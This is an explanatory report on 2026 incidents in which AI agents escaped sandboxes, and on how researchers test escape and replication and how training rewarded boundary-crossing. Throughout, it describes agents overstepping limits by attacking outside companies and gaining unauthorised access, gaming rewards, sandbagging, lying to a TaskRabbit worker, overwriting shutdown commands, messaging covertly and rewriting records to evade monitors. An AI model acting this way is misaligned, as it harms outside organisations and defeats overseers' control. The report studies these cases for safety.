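Anthropic's search had missed some runs. While gathering records for METR in August, the company found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January after being unable to abandon its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of all kinds and found no other case as serious. The January incident went unnoticed until the company searched its records seven months later, so a count of known escapes may miss others.

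### Later disclosures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported an incident, in which it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about one run in twelve). That rate is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but an unsanctioned action can be much milder than breaking into a company. Anthropic plans to examine the records of an incident that the institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

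More cases involving OpenAI came out in the autumn. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that the company's agents had taken over a German forum and that OpenAI had waited weeks to disclose it. OpenAI called the takeover a misalignment. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI had strengthened its security after July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the changes were insufficient. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

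The two cases that became public in November were milder. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal model tried to build its own way onto the internet after its permitted connection failed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, so nothing escaped. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's guess that this behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

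The total number of incidents is in dispute. California's lawsuit mentions at least 80, including some that affected the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to Inc. Russia. Centrum.cz describes the 80 as cases in which agents acted outside their set limits, so the total could include many agents that never left a sandbox. OpenAI denies having systematically neglected safety. Until the individual cases are public, the figure is best treated as an allegation of general misbehaviour rather than a count of escapes.

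The table compares the better documented escapes. Nobody had asked for any of them, so the table lists the task each agent had been given.

| Case | Assigned task | Way out | Safeguards | Outsiders affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | Attack a practice computer | Opening left | Not yet in place | None | OpenAI |
| ROME, 2025 | Software tasks in training | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Alibaba's firewall |
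| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack an invented target | Opening left | Off | Several organisations | Anthropic, seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attack an invented target | Opening left | Off | One company | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Attack an invented target | Opening left | Off | 15 systems and a security company's database | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Anthropic's research model | Attack an invented target | Opening left | Off | One company | Anthropic, in its July review |
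| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Attack a practice program | Control defeated | Off | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and others | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent, 20 September 2026 | A training task | Control defeated | Unclear | An outside chatbot service | OpenAI |

Six of the eight agents or groups of agents had been told to attack something, usually with their safeguards off. Their cases are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would break out while booking a flight or fixing a spreadsheet. The other two, ROME and the September agent, were in ordinary training when they made outside connections.

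### Bad test environments or misaligned agents?

Many security practitioners think the incidents reveal more about the test environments than about AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials, the same advice it would have given before AI agents existed. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. A manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the instructions described one boundary while the technology enforced another, a familiar problem with firewalls and user permissions.

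They are right about prevention. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, and that stating which systems were off limits might have been enough to prevent them. OpenAI's agents did defeat a control, but through a service that had already failed once that month. The software developer Willison (2026) saw "something of a pattern" as soon as Anthropic published its findings. Part of that pattern is that both companies ran their most dangerous tests in environments they hadn't checked well enough.

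But a missing barrier doesn't explain why an agent attacked a company once it was outside. Clients expect human security testers to stop if they stray onto a real company's network. Anthropic thought a human in Mythos 5's position would probably have realised the package was going onto the real PyPI.

Anthropic has moved towards explaining its incidents as misalignment. In July it called them closer to an operational failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It then restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence one piece at a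 time, without the rest of the run. This suggests that the task had biased the model's judgement, and that its claim to be in a simulation was partly an excuse.

The other two models did better. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it. The research model's decision to stop had been one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, but the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. METR's account of why agents attacked Hugging Face calls for the same caution, because it also relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

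Cotra and her fellow investigators agree that ExploitGym contributed to the attack, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat and launching so many agents at once let them organise. They also call the attack a misalignment incident. Their finding that agents knew the attack was wrong and joined anyway is the strongest evidence against blaming the environment alone.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in November, when he told an audience that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI. The first claim is reasonable if losing control includes losing it for a few days, because OpenAI couldn't restrain agents it didn't know had escaped. The second goes beyond OpenAI's account. The agents gained administrator control over parts of its research systems, but the company reports no effect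 on its products or customer data from the July activity, and it shut the agents down once it noticed them.

After the incident, OpenAI ran the same models in different environments. It found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. The same model can be much more likely to attack outside systems in a bare test environment than in a product.

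Different models also behave very differently in the same environment. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident in which the task had no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In the UK institute's simulated tests, the newer model did worse. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cybersecurity classifiers off, attacked simulated outsiders without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models aren't reliably safer or more dangerous in this respect, so developers have to test each one.

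Anthropic found escapes in only six of 141,006 runs, at least partly because an open connection, a task with no permitted solution and a model willing to break the rules rarely occurred together. When they did, an attack was likely, as the 80% figure indicates. Developers can make such combinations rarer but probably can't eliminate them. OpenAI says that training on such a large scale makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

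Anthropic's simulated tests cannot distinguish a model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, and may be harmless outside one, from a dangerous model that calls every environment a simulation. In every case where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something harmful, it had first stated, correctly, that its environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 had said the same about its environment when it was on the real internet.

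## How have researchers tested whether AI systems can escape?

Anthropic restarted its models from recorded runs to see what they would do when nobody had told them to break out. In the best-known research on escape, by contrast, testers tell a model to do something dangerous in a setting they control and see how far it gets. When it fails, they often change its tools or instructions and let it try again. So researchers did iterate towards dangerous behaviour, and they have described this openly. At first, though, they were mainly iterating towards autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and obtains the means to keep running there, which doesn't necessarily involve getting out of a sandbox.

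### Helping the model succeed

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained the procedure in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from that June. The testers begin with a threat, in this case an AI system that seizes power on its own. They consider the easiest way it could do that and turn the hardest steps into tasks. One task is to use a credit card to set up a server running a copy of the model.

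The testers then describe the task and the tools to the model and watch how it fails. If it might have succeeded with slightly different tools, they supply those tools and "iterate from there". Finally, they compare the results with a threshold, which for ARC Evals was whether the model could plausibly replicate on its own if no human tried to stop it. Barnes thought developers should scale up models more capable than GPT-4 only if evaluators had found them below this threshold or the developer could offer another argument that the result would be safe.

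Testers have reason to help a model do things they hope it can't do, because they may otherwise underestimate it. For example, if a model fails to open an online account because its browser tool is faulty, and the testers stop there, they will record that it can't open accounts even though it could with a better browser. Such a mistake may put a dangerous model into general use, which is worse than delaying a harmless product because a test made it look too dangerous. Far more people will also try out prompts after the release than before it, so they may find abilities the testers missed.

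The tools a model is given can make a large difference to its performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing, compares models in a minimal set-up with models running in the best software that outsiders had built around them. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a minimal set-up hadn't matched the previous generation's best agent, though the gap has recently narrowed. A tester who uses only a minimal set-up may therefore be measuring a weaker system than people already use.

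ARC Evals couldn't train GPT-4 further, so people helped the model during tests to make up for the missing training. A person sometimes chose the most promising of several next steps the model proposed, or corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed. Barnes justified this help as a safety margin, because she expected further training to remove those mistakes. If she was wrong about that, the test would overstate what the model could do. Barnes said that even with this help, her team hadn't found ways to make the models improve "all that much" on its tasks.

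### The TaskRabbit story

The most famous result of these tests involves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 couldn't solve one, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal what it was and replied that it had a vision impairment.

People who retell the story of GPT-4 and TaskRabbit often leave out what the researchers contributed. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit. It also points out that the prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone hinted that the model should lie.

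Barnes didn't think having a human browse for the model affected the conclusions much, because she was fairly confident that models would soon be able to browse for themselves. OpenAI had introduced plug-ins for this by the time of the interview. Suggesting TaskRabbit to the model is a more serious problem, because thinking of hiring somebody is part of the ability being tested. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have come up with the plan itself.

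### Twelve tasks that are easier than replication

Later that year, the team described its method in much more detail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). ARC Evals called the work a pilot study and hoped it would be a step towards the "dangerous capability evaluations" discussed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023).

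They counted a system as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it could do four things without help:

- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new computers and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

The researchers deliberately left escape out of their definition of replication. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had leaked or stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A leaked or stolen model is already outside its developer's systems, so it doesn't need to escape from them. A high replication score is therefore weak evidence that a model could get out of a sandbox.

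Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on GPT-4 (one of them on a pre-release version) and one on Claude. Each agent tried each of twelve tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted any emails and played the student themselves.

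When an agent refused a task, a person edited its output, replacing "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model continued from there. One agent's attempt at the email task needed ten of these edits, about 6% of its actions.

The four agents completed only 9 of the 48 runs, and on 8 of the 12 tasks, every agent failed. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure the program controlling it would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut that program down if the researchers had not given it a simulated one.

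The researchers had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than replication, so an agent capable of replicating should have been able to do most or all of them. These agents failed most of them, which made the researchers confident that the agents were far from being able to replicate. Completing all twelve tasks would not have shown that an agent could replicate, because it might still fail to do so in the real world.

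Kinniment and colleagues limited their reassuring conclusion to the agents they had tested. They said the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, or about the same models after extra training. They had some evidence that extra training could improve performance. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the earlier version, although that training wasn't aimed at replication. The agent with the earlier version also had a shorter working memory, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

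### From 5% to 60%

Such testing later became fairly routine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eight assessments between August 2024 and April 2025, six in partnership with the developer. The best measure of progress on replication is RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK institute published in 2025. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there.

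UK AISI reports results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Those two models' chances of replicating could be well below 60%, because a model has to complete every stage to replicate, and the average can include a stage it almost never completes. For example, a model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% at four stages would average 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row would be only about 4%. The real results were also uneven. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. UK AISI also notes that the tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to remain undetected throughout. It judged that current models were unlikely to succeed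 outside the laboratory.

Retries raise a model's chance of replicating. If a model has a 60% chance of passing each of four stages and gets one try at each, it completes all four about 13% of the time. With three tries at each stage, this rises to about 77%. Whether a model can replicate may therefore depend as much on how many retries its environment allows as on how skilled it is.

Models could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that some models can do this when testers tell them to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found no case of a model reasoning about an intention to underperform. The search might have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

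More recent tests deal with escape itself. A 2026 benchmark measures whether models can get out of software containers, a common kind of sandbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, describes sandbox tests on an early version of the model. That version was very good at escaping sandboxes that had known flaws or were badly configured, but it failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

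That result fits the incidents of 2026, most of which began with an opening people had left by mistake. But the model's performance on the cybersecurity tests was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it might have done better with a higher limit. And three months after the system card appeared, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

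### What Mythos Preview did when a tester asked it to escape

Anthropic also reports an escape by an earlier version of Mythos Preview that its staff were already using. In a test of the model's behaviour, a simulated user told it to try to escape from its secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The computer was meant to reach only a small number of approved services, but the model gained broad internet access and sent the researcher an unexpected email.

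Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The model had left its sandbox but couldn't have kept running without Anthropic, which stresses that the model did not fully escape its control. The model's weights were on a separate, better protected system, and it didn't show that it could reach them or any of the company's internal systems.

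A tester had asked for the escape, so only the posts are evidence of propensity, and they are weak evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts there were or how often the model published anything. A model told to prove it can get out may also assume that publicizing the escape is part of the task. The mistake was still serious, because anyone who found the posts could have learned how to defeat the same control.

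Anthropic's test was also flawed because the barrier stood between the model and the real internet, and the model's success had consequences that the testers hadn't planned for. In 2023, ARC Evals had intercepted its agents' emails, so a successful attack would have reached nobody.

### One success in fifty tries

A report that a model "can escape" leaves out how many tries it needed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n tries is

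1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an AI system escapes in 5% of attempts, the chance that it escapes at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Both "AI escapes from its sandbox" and "AI fails to escape 95% of the time" could therefore be accurate headlines for the same experiment.

How useful a low success rate is depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Anthropic found that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, a rate of at most 1%. That is enough for an attacker who can make several hundred attempts and needs only one to work, but it's much less useful to an agent whose first failure sets off an alarm.

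The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and they may not be. Suppose one sandbox in twenty has a flaw the model can exploit, and the model always escapes from those sandboxes and never from the others. Its success rate over many different sandboxes is 5%. But if a tester picks one sandbox at random and runs the model in it 50 times, the chance of seeing any escape is also 5%, not 92%. To interpret the headline, you'd need to know whether the 50 tries took place in the same sandbox.

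Repetition matters just as much when a model fails. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times, and a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time. Even 50 failures out of 50 are compatible with a success rate of nearly 6%. A developer that launched 10,000 agents with that rate could expect more than 500 successes. Kinniment and colleagues ran each task only once, using a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choices. This made the runs easier to reproduce, but it also made the test unlikely to reveal anything the agents could do only occasionally.

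### Did the testers lead the models to it?

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, is repeating the mistakes of ape language research in the 1970s. Several researchers at that time thought they had taught apes to use language, including the psychologist Herb Terrace, who was studying a chimpanzee called Nim. Then Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. All twelve critics of the scheming research worked at the UK institute, which itself tests AI systems for scheming, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who don't take the risk seriously.

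Critics object to tests that tell a model to achieve a goal "at all costs" and leave it only an unethical way to do so, because the model may just be following instructions. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair. The researchers acknowledged that their scenario had ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and had put the model under strong pressure.

Other tests give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to allow somebody to shut it down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert while saying that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the desserts, although the conflict has the same form. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess for including unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack", since these may simply have been bad moves. But they accept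 the study's main finding about OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

In the early replication tests, Kinniment and colleagues' standing instructions told their simplest agent that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", and people overrode the agents' refusals. The researchers said they were testing ability and not inclination, and for that purpose it makes sense to tell a model what you want and override its refusals. But the tests are worthless as a measure of what the agents were inclined to do, so the results are not evidence that GPT-4 wanted power.

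Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capability without the propensity to use it is a risk "of a different order", because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reassuring only if the right person gives the instructions. A compliant model will also obey a thief who has stolen its weights, which is the situation the 2023 threshold was designed for.

The best reply to the criticism that researchers lead models into misbehaving is the cases where nobody wrote a story to provoke them. Summerfield and colleagues themselves mention a test in which models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents from its staff's use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In several, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. Occasionally it tried to get round an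 obstacle after the software had warned it not to. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unacceptable means, and wasn't pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

Anthropic's artificial tests hadn't revealed how serious this could be. They didn't closely reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble occurred, and in tests that isolated the model's inclinations, every version seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6. So a contrived test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Neither these incidents nor UK AISI's tests support the more dramatic fear that models will try to replicate without being asked. UK AISI had no evidence of such an attempt by the end of the period its trends report covers.

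Researchers have also tried to make their tests less contrived. UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated research work at an AI company to examine whether models would sabotage safety research and how well they could tell a test from real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail scenarios, describes case studies of agents sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Case studies can show that something can happen, but not how often it does.

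The controls that Summerfield and colleagues recommend would be easy to add to a test of escape. A tester could give the river-forecasting agent the same repair in the same sandbox many times, sometimes asking it to get out, sometimes not mentioning the boundary, and sometimes forbidding it to cross. The tester could also replace the boundary with a harmless rule, such as a requirement to use last month's data even though this month's is better. If the agent broke the harmless rule as often as it crossed the forbidden boundary, it would probably be handling conflicting instructions badly, and clearer instructions might fix that. If it followed the harmless rule but still crossed the boundary, the developer would have a much stronger reason to worry.

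## Did developers train AI systems towards this capability?

Testers mostly draw out abilities a model already has, so the skill they find must have come from its training. There is no public evidence that any developer set out to train a model to escape. But OpenAI has found that its training rewarded agents for going outside the bounds of their tasks. OpenAI has also deliberately trained models in skills that help with escape, such as persisting at hard tasks.

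Training can make an agent better at exploiting software without making it more likely to use that skill against its own containment, and it can also raise that likelihood without improving the skill. Anthropic's statements about what it intended are mostly about the skill, while OpenAI's evidence from training is mostly about the likelihood of using it this way.

### What Anthropic says it didn't train

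Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assessed Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day Anthropic announced the model. They wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They added that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

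That is plausible, because attack and repair are largely the same work. A programmer fixing a security flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it both read unfamiliar code, guess where it goes wrong, and run it to check the guess. Their work differs only after they understand the flaw, when the programmer removes it and the attacker writes an exploit.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the Firefox test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two working attacks. Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded another 29 times. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

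A jump like this can happen without special training, because steady progress at ordinary programming could look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. As an invented example, suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete all ten in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete them in about 60%.

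Some of the new skill bears directly on containment. At a user's request, Mythos Preview wrote an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart, which cloud companies rely on to separate their customers, but it couldn't turn it into a working attack.

People who repeat Anthropic's statement sometimes drop the word "explicitly". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than the original. A model can learn about attacks from the bug reports and security manuals in its general training text. Its programming exercises can include repairing security flaws, a normal part of programming. It can also earn rewards for breaking out of a badly built exercise. In each case, the developer could truthfully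 say that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to attack anything.

Anthropic was firmer about a later model, Claude Opus 5, saying that, as with Opus 4.8, it had intentionally avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 still improved a lot at these tasks, coming close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remaining well behind at exploiting them.

This is better evidence for the by-product explanation than the statement about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic claims that it did not train the skill directly and the skill appeared anyway. But the support is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Mythos 5's lead in exploitation could come from training on cybersecurity tasks, from accidental practice, or from some other difference between the models. To tell which, you would need to compare two models whose training was otherwise identical.

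Similar progress at another company would also suggest a common cause. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This only weakly supports the by-product explanation, because OpenAI had reportedly trained an earlier model to look for software flaws.

There is fairly good evidence that general improvement produces much of this skill, although it rests on developers' descriptions of training that nobody else can inspect. It is clearer that the skill was foreseeable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI therefore expected the skill and prepared for it, which makes the result deliberate if foreseeing it is enough.

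The case against Anthropic is slightly weaker. It tested each model and could see the trend, but a month before the announcement it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It may have expected the new model to be more dangerous, but not by this much.

### Rewarded for going out of bounds

OpenAI's evidence comes from training runs, beginning two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. After working for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the service that supplied its software. It failed, but left a file on the service.

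Four days later, another agent needed a protein data file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from one another. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board.

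The research model that led the July attack was in training while this message board and the route to the internet were open. That doesn't prove the model learned anything from them, but when OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found agents earning rewards for similar behaviour.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. It used a weakness in the set-up to get the hidden copy and submitted that. The automatic check rewarded the submission because it matched perfectly.

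Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself more permissions than it was supposed to have, and changed the time directly. It also earned a reward. An agent that stayed within its limits could not have completed the task.

Tasks like the social media post can have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task that can be done by permitted means, and 60 succeed that way while three succeed by crossing a boundary. Crossings make up about 5% of the successes. If another 100 agents attempt a task that is impossible by permitted means, and three succeed by crossing the boundary, crossings make up all of the successes. Training strengthens whatever the successful attempts have in common, so the second task reinforces only crossing.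 The model also learns to cross when permitted methods don't work. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents were especially likely to probe their environment when expected tools or internet access were missing.

OpenAI then searched the agents' written reasoning to see how such behaviour had changed during training. Overall, the agents cheated increasingly often over the training runs that contributed to the July incident, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. They also probed systems outside the task increasingly often over the part of one run that OpenAI charted. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as messages sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

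OpenAI thinks the messages began as a side effect of deliberately training its models to divide work among several agents, using an official communication tool. Agents learned that cooperating earned rewards, and in rare cases they improvised a way to do it when the tool was switched off. Those improvised messages then earned rewards too. Persistence developed similarly. OpenAI wanted models that keep working on hard problems, and the models it trained also rarely gave up on impossible ones.

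This is the best evidence any developer has published that training accidentally strengthened the readiness to escape. It includes a mechanism, examples of the wrong behaviour being rewarded, and a rate that moved in the direction expected from the mechanism. OpenAI also had little to gain by admitting it, although an accident is less embarrassing than most other explanations.

The rising rate has other possible explanations. A model that is improving overall will also find more openings, so it might probe more often even if probing were never rewarded. It might also have started to write about its probing more openly, making it easier to count. And OpenAI examined these runs after the incident, when it knew what it was looking for. The best check would be to repeat part of the training without the broken tasks. If probing still rose, the rewards for it would be a less likely cause.

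Nobody outside OpenAI has examined whether training led to the model's behavior. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave training out of their inquiry, so their findings can't explain why the model was inclined to behave as it did.

The behaviour was accidental in the sense that OpenAI didn't aim at it, but the company had enough warning to look for it. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. It also notes that people often want an intelligent agent to find unexpected shortcuts. That is reasonable, but it means the company knew that its training would sometimes reward the wrong thing. By late May, one of its teams had also seen agents going online without permission.

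### Anthropic's account of its own training

Anthropic had similar problems but explains them differently. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company checked Mythos Preview's training tasks in advance for rewards that the model could earn improperly and instructions that conflicted with the reward. Anthropic fixed the numerous faults it found, but the model still trained on some faulty tasks that the check missed. Anthropic hasn't measured how many faults the check misses.

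During training, the company's monitors saw the model giving itself more access within its environment when something blocked it. They found no clear case of deception or very surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of an unexpected lasting goal. In the terms used earlier for the river-forecasting agent, this looks like persistence rather than a drive to acquire resources.

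Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might teach a model to seek power. It checked whether each task rewarded goals with far-reaching effects on the world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help to earn the reward. No task scored highly. This is somewhat reassuring about power-seeking, but less so about sandbox escape. A spreadsheet exercise has nothing to do with power, so a reviewer would have no reason to worry about it unless they noticed that the model couldn't access its documents.

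The reliability of Anthropic's account depends on how good its monitors are. In a company test on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitors flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. One hack they missed was an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classified as inefficient work. Monitors might misclassify an agent testing the limits of its sandbox in the same way.

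Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks so that they would be harder to notice. No record dropped below the severe level after a single rewrite, but about 40% did when the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning. The company considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against these monitors, so they get no such practice.

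In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that assigned rewards access to the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid. This makes the record a little harder to interpret, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

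Anthropic concludes that the model's overreaching was mainly "accidental misgeneralization". On this account, each training example can be harmless while the full set teaches the wrong lesson. A model trained on thousands of obstacles it was right to get round, and hardly any it should have respected, may learn to get round obstacles in general. Anthropic accepts that direct rewards for similar behaviour may have contributed, but gives them a smaller role than OpenAI's account does.

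After seeing the problem in early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks designed to induce the model to escalate its access, delete things or exceed its instructions, and penalised it when it did. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so misbehaving more discreetly would not earn the model any reward. In some tasks, the misbehaviour had already happened when the model took over, and the model had to disclose what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

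Anthropic believes this was the right remedy because the earlier training lacked such cases. But success with the new tasks wouldn't show that this explanation is right, because penalties should help both a model that never learned to respect limits and one that learned from its rewards to ignore them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a smaller example of the same approach. Earlier coding models tended to destroy users' work when a user changed a file the model was editing. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving those changes intact. Developers can train a model to respect a particular boundary only after they have identified it.

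### Did Mythos Preview practise on its own sandbox?

Some critics think Anthropic's faulty tasks explain part of Mythos Preview's skill at getting around restrictions, as well as its readiness to do so. According to Anthropic's system card, the model got past network restrictions and downloaded data that shortened its task in about 0.01% of training episodes. It seems to have given itself extra access inside its environment more often.

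That percentage could still represent many episodes. Anthropic hasn't published the total, but if it were 100 million, which is in line with one rough outside estimate, 0.01% would be 10,000. A model rewarded thousands of times for getting past network restrictions would have had a good deal of practice. On this argument, it would be accurate but misleading to say that nobody explicitly trained the model in these skills.

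The model reached the internet when it shouldn't have, and it gained permissions inside its training sandbox that nobody meant it to have. Gaining those permissions counts as getting past a control, because limits on permissions are part of what makes the environment a sandbox. As far as anyone has reported, the model never broke out of its training sandboxes into Anthropic's own systems, so critics were wrong when they first described this as hacking Anthropic.

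The claim about skill is open to stronger objections. The number of episodes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and some of the crossings may have earned no reward. More importantly, doing the same thing 10,000 times teaches little after the first few hundred. In a later test of its behaviour, Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox by the same method it had used in training. This suggests that training taught it that method, but also that it hadn't learned a wide range of them. The ways it gained extra permissions were probably more varied, since developers tend to close each one after they find it.

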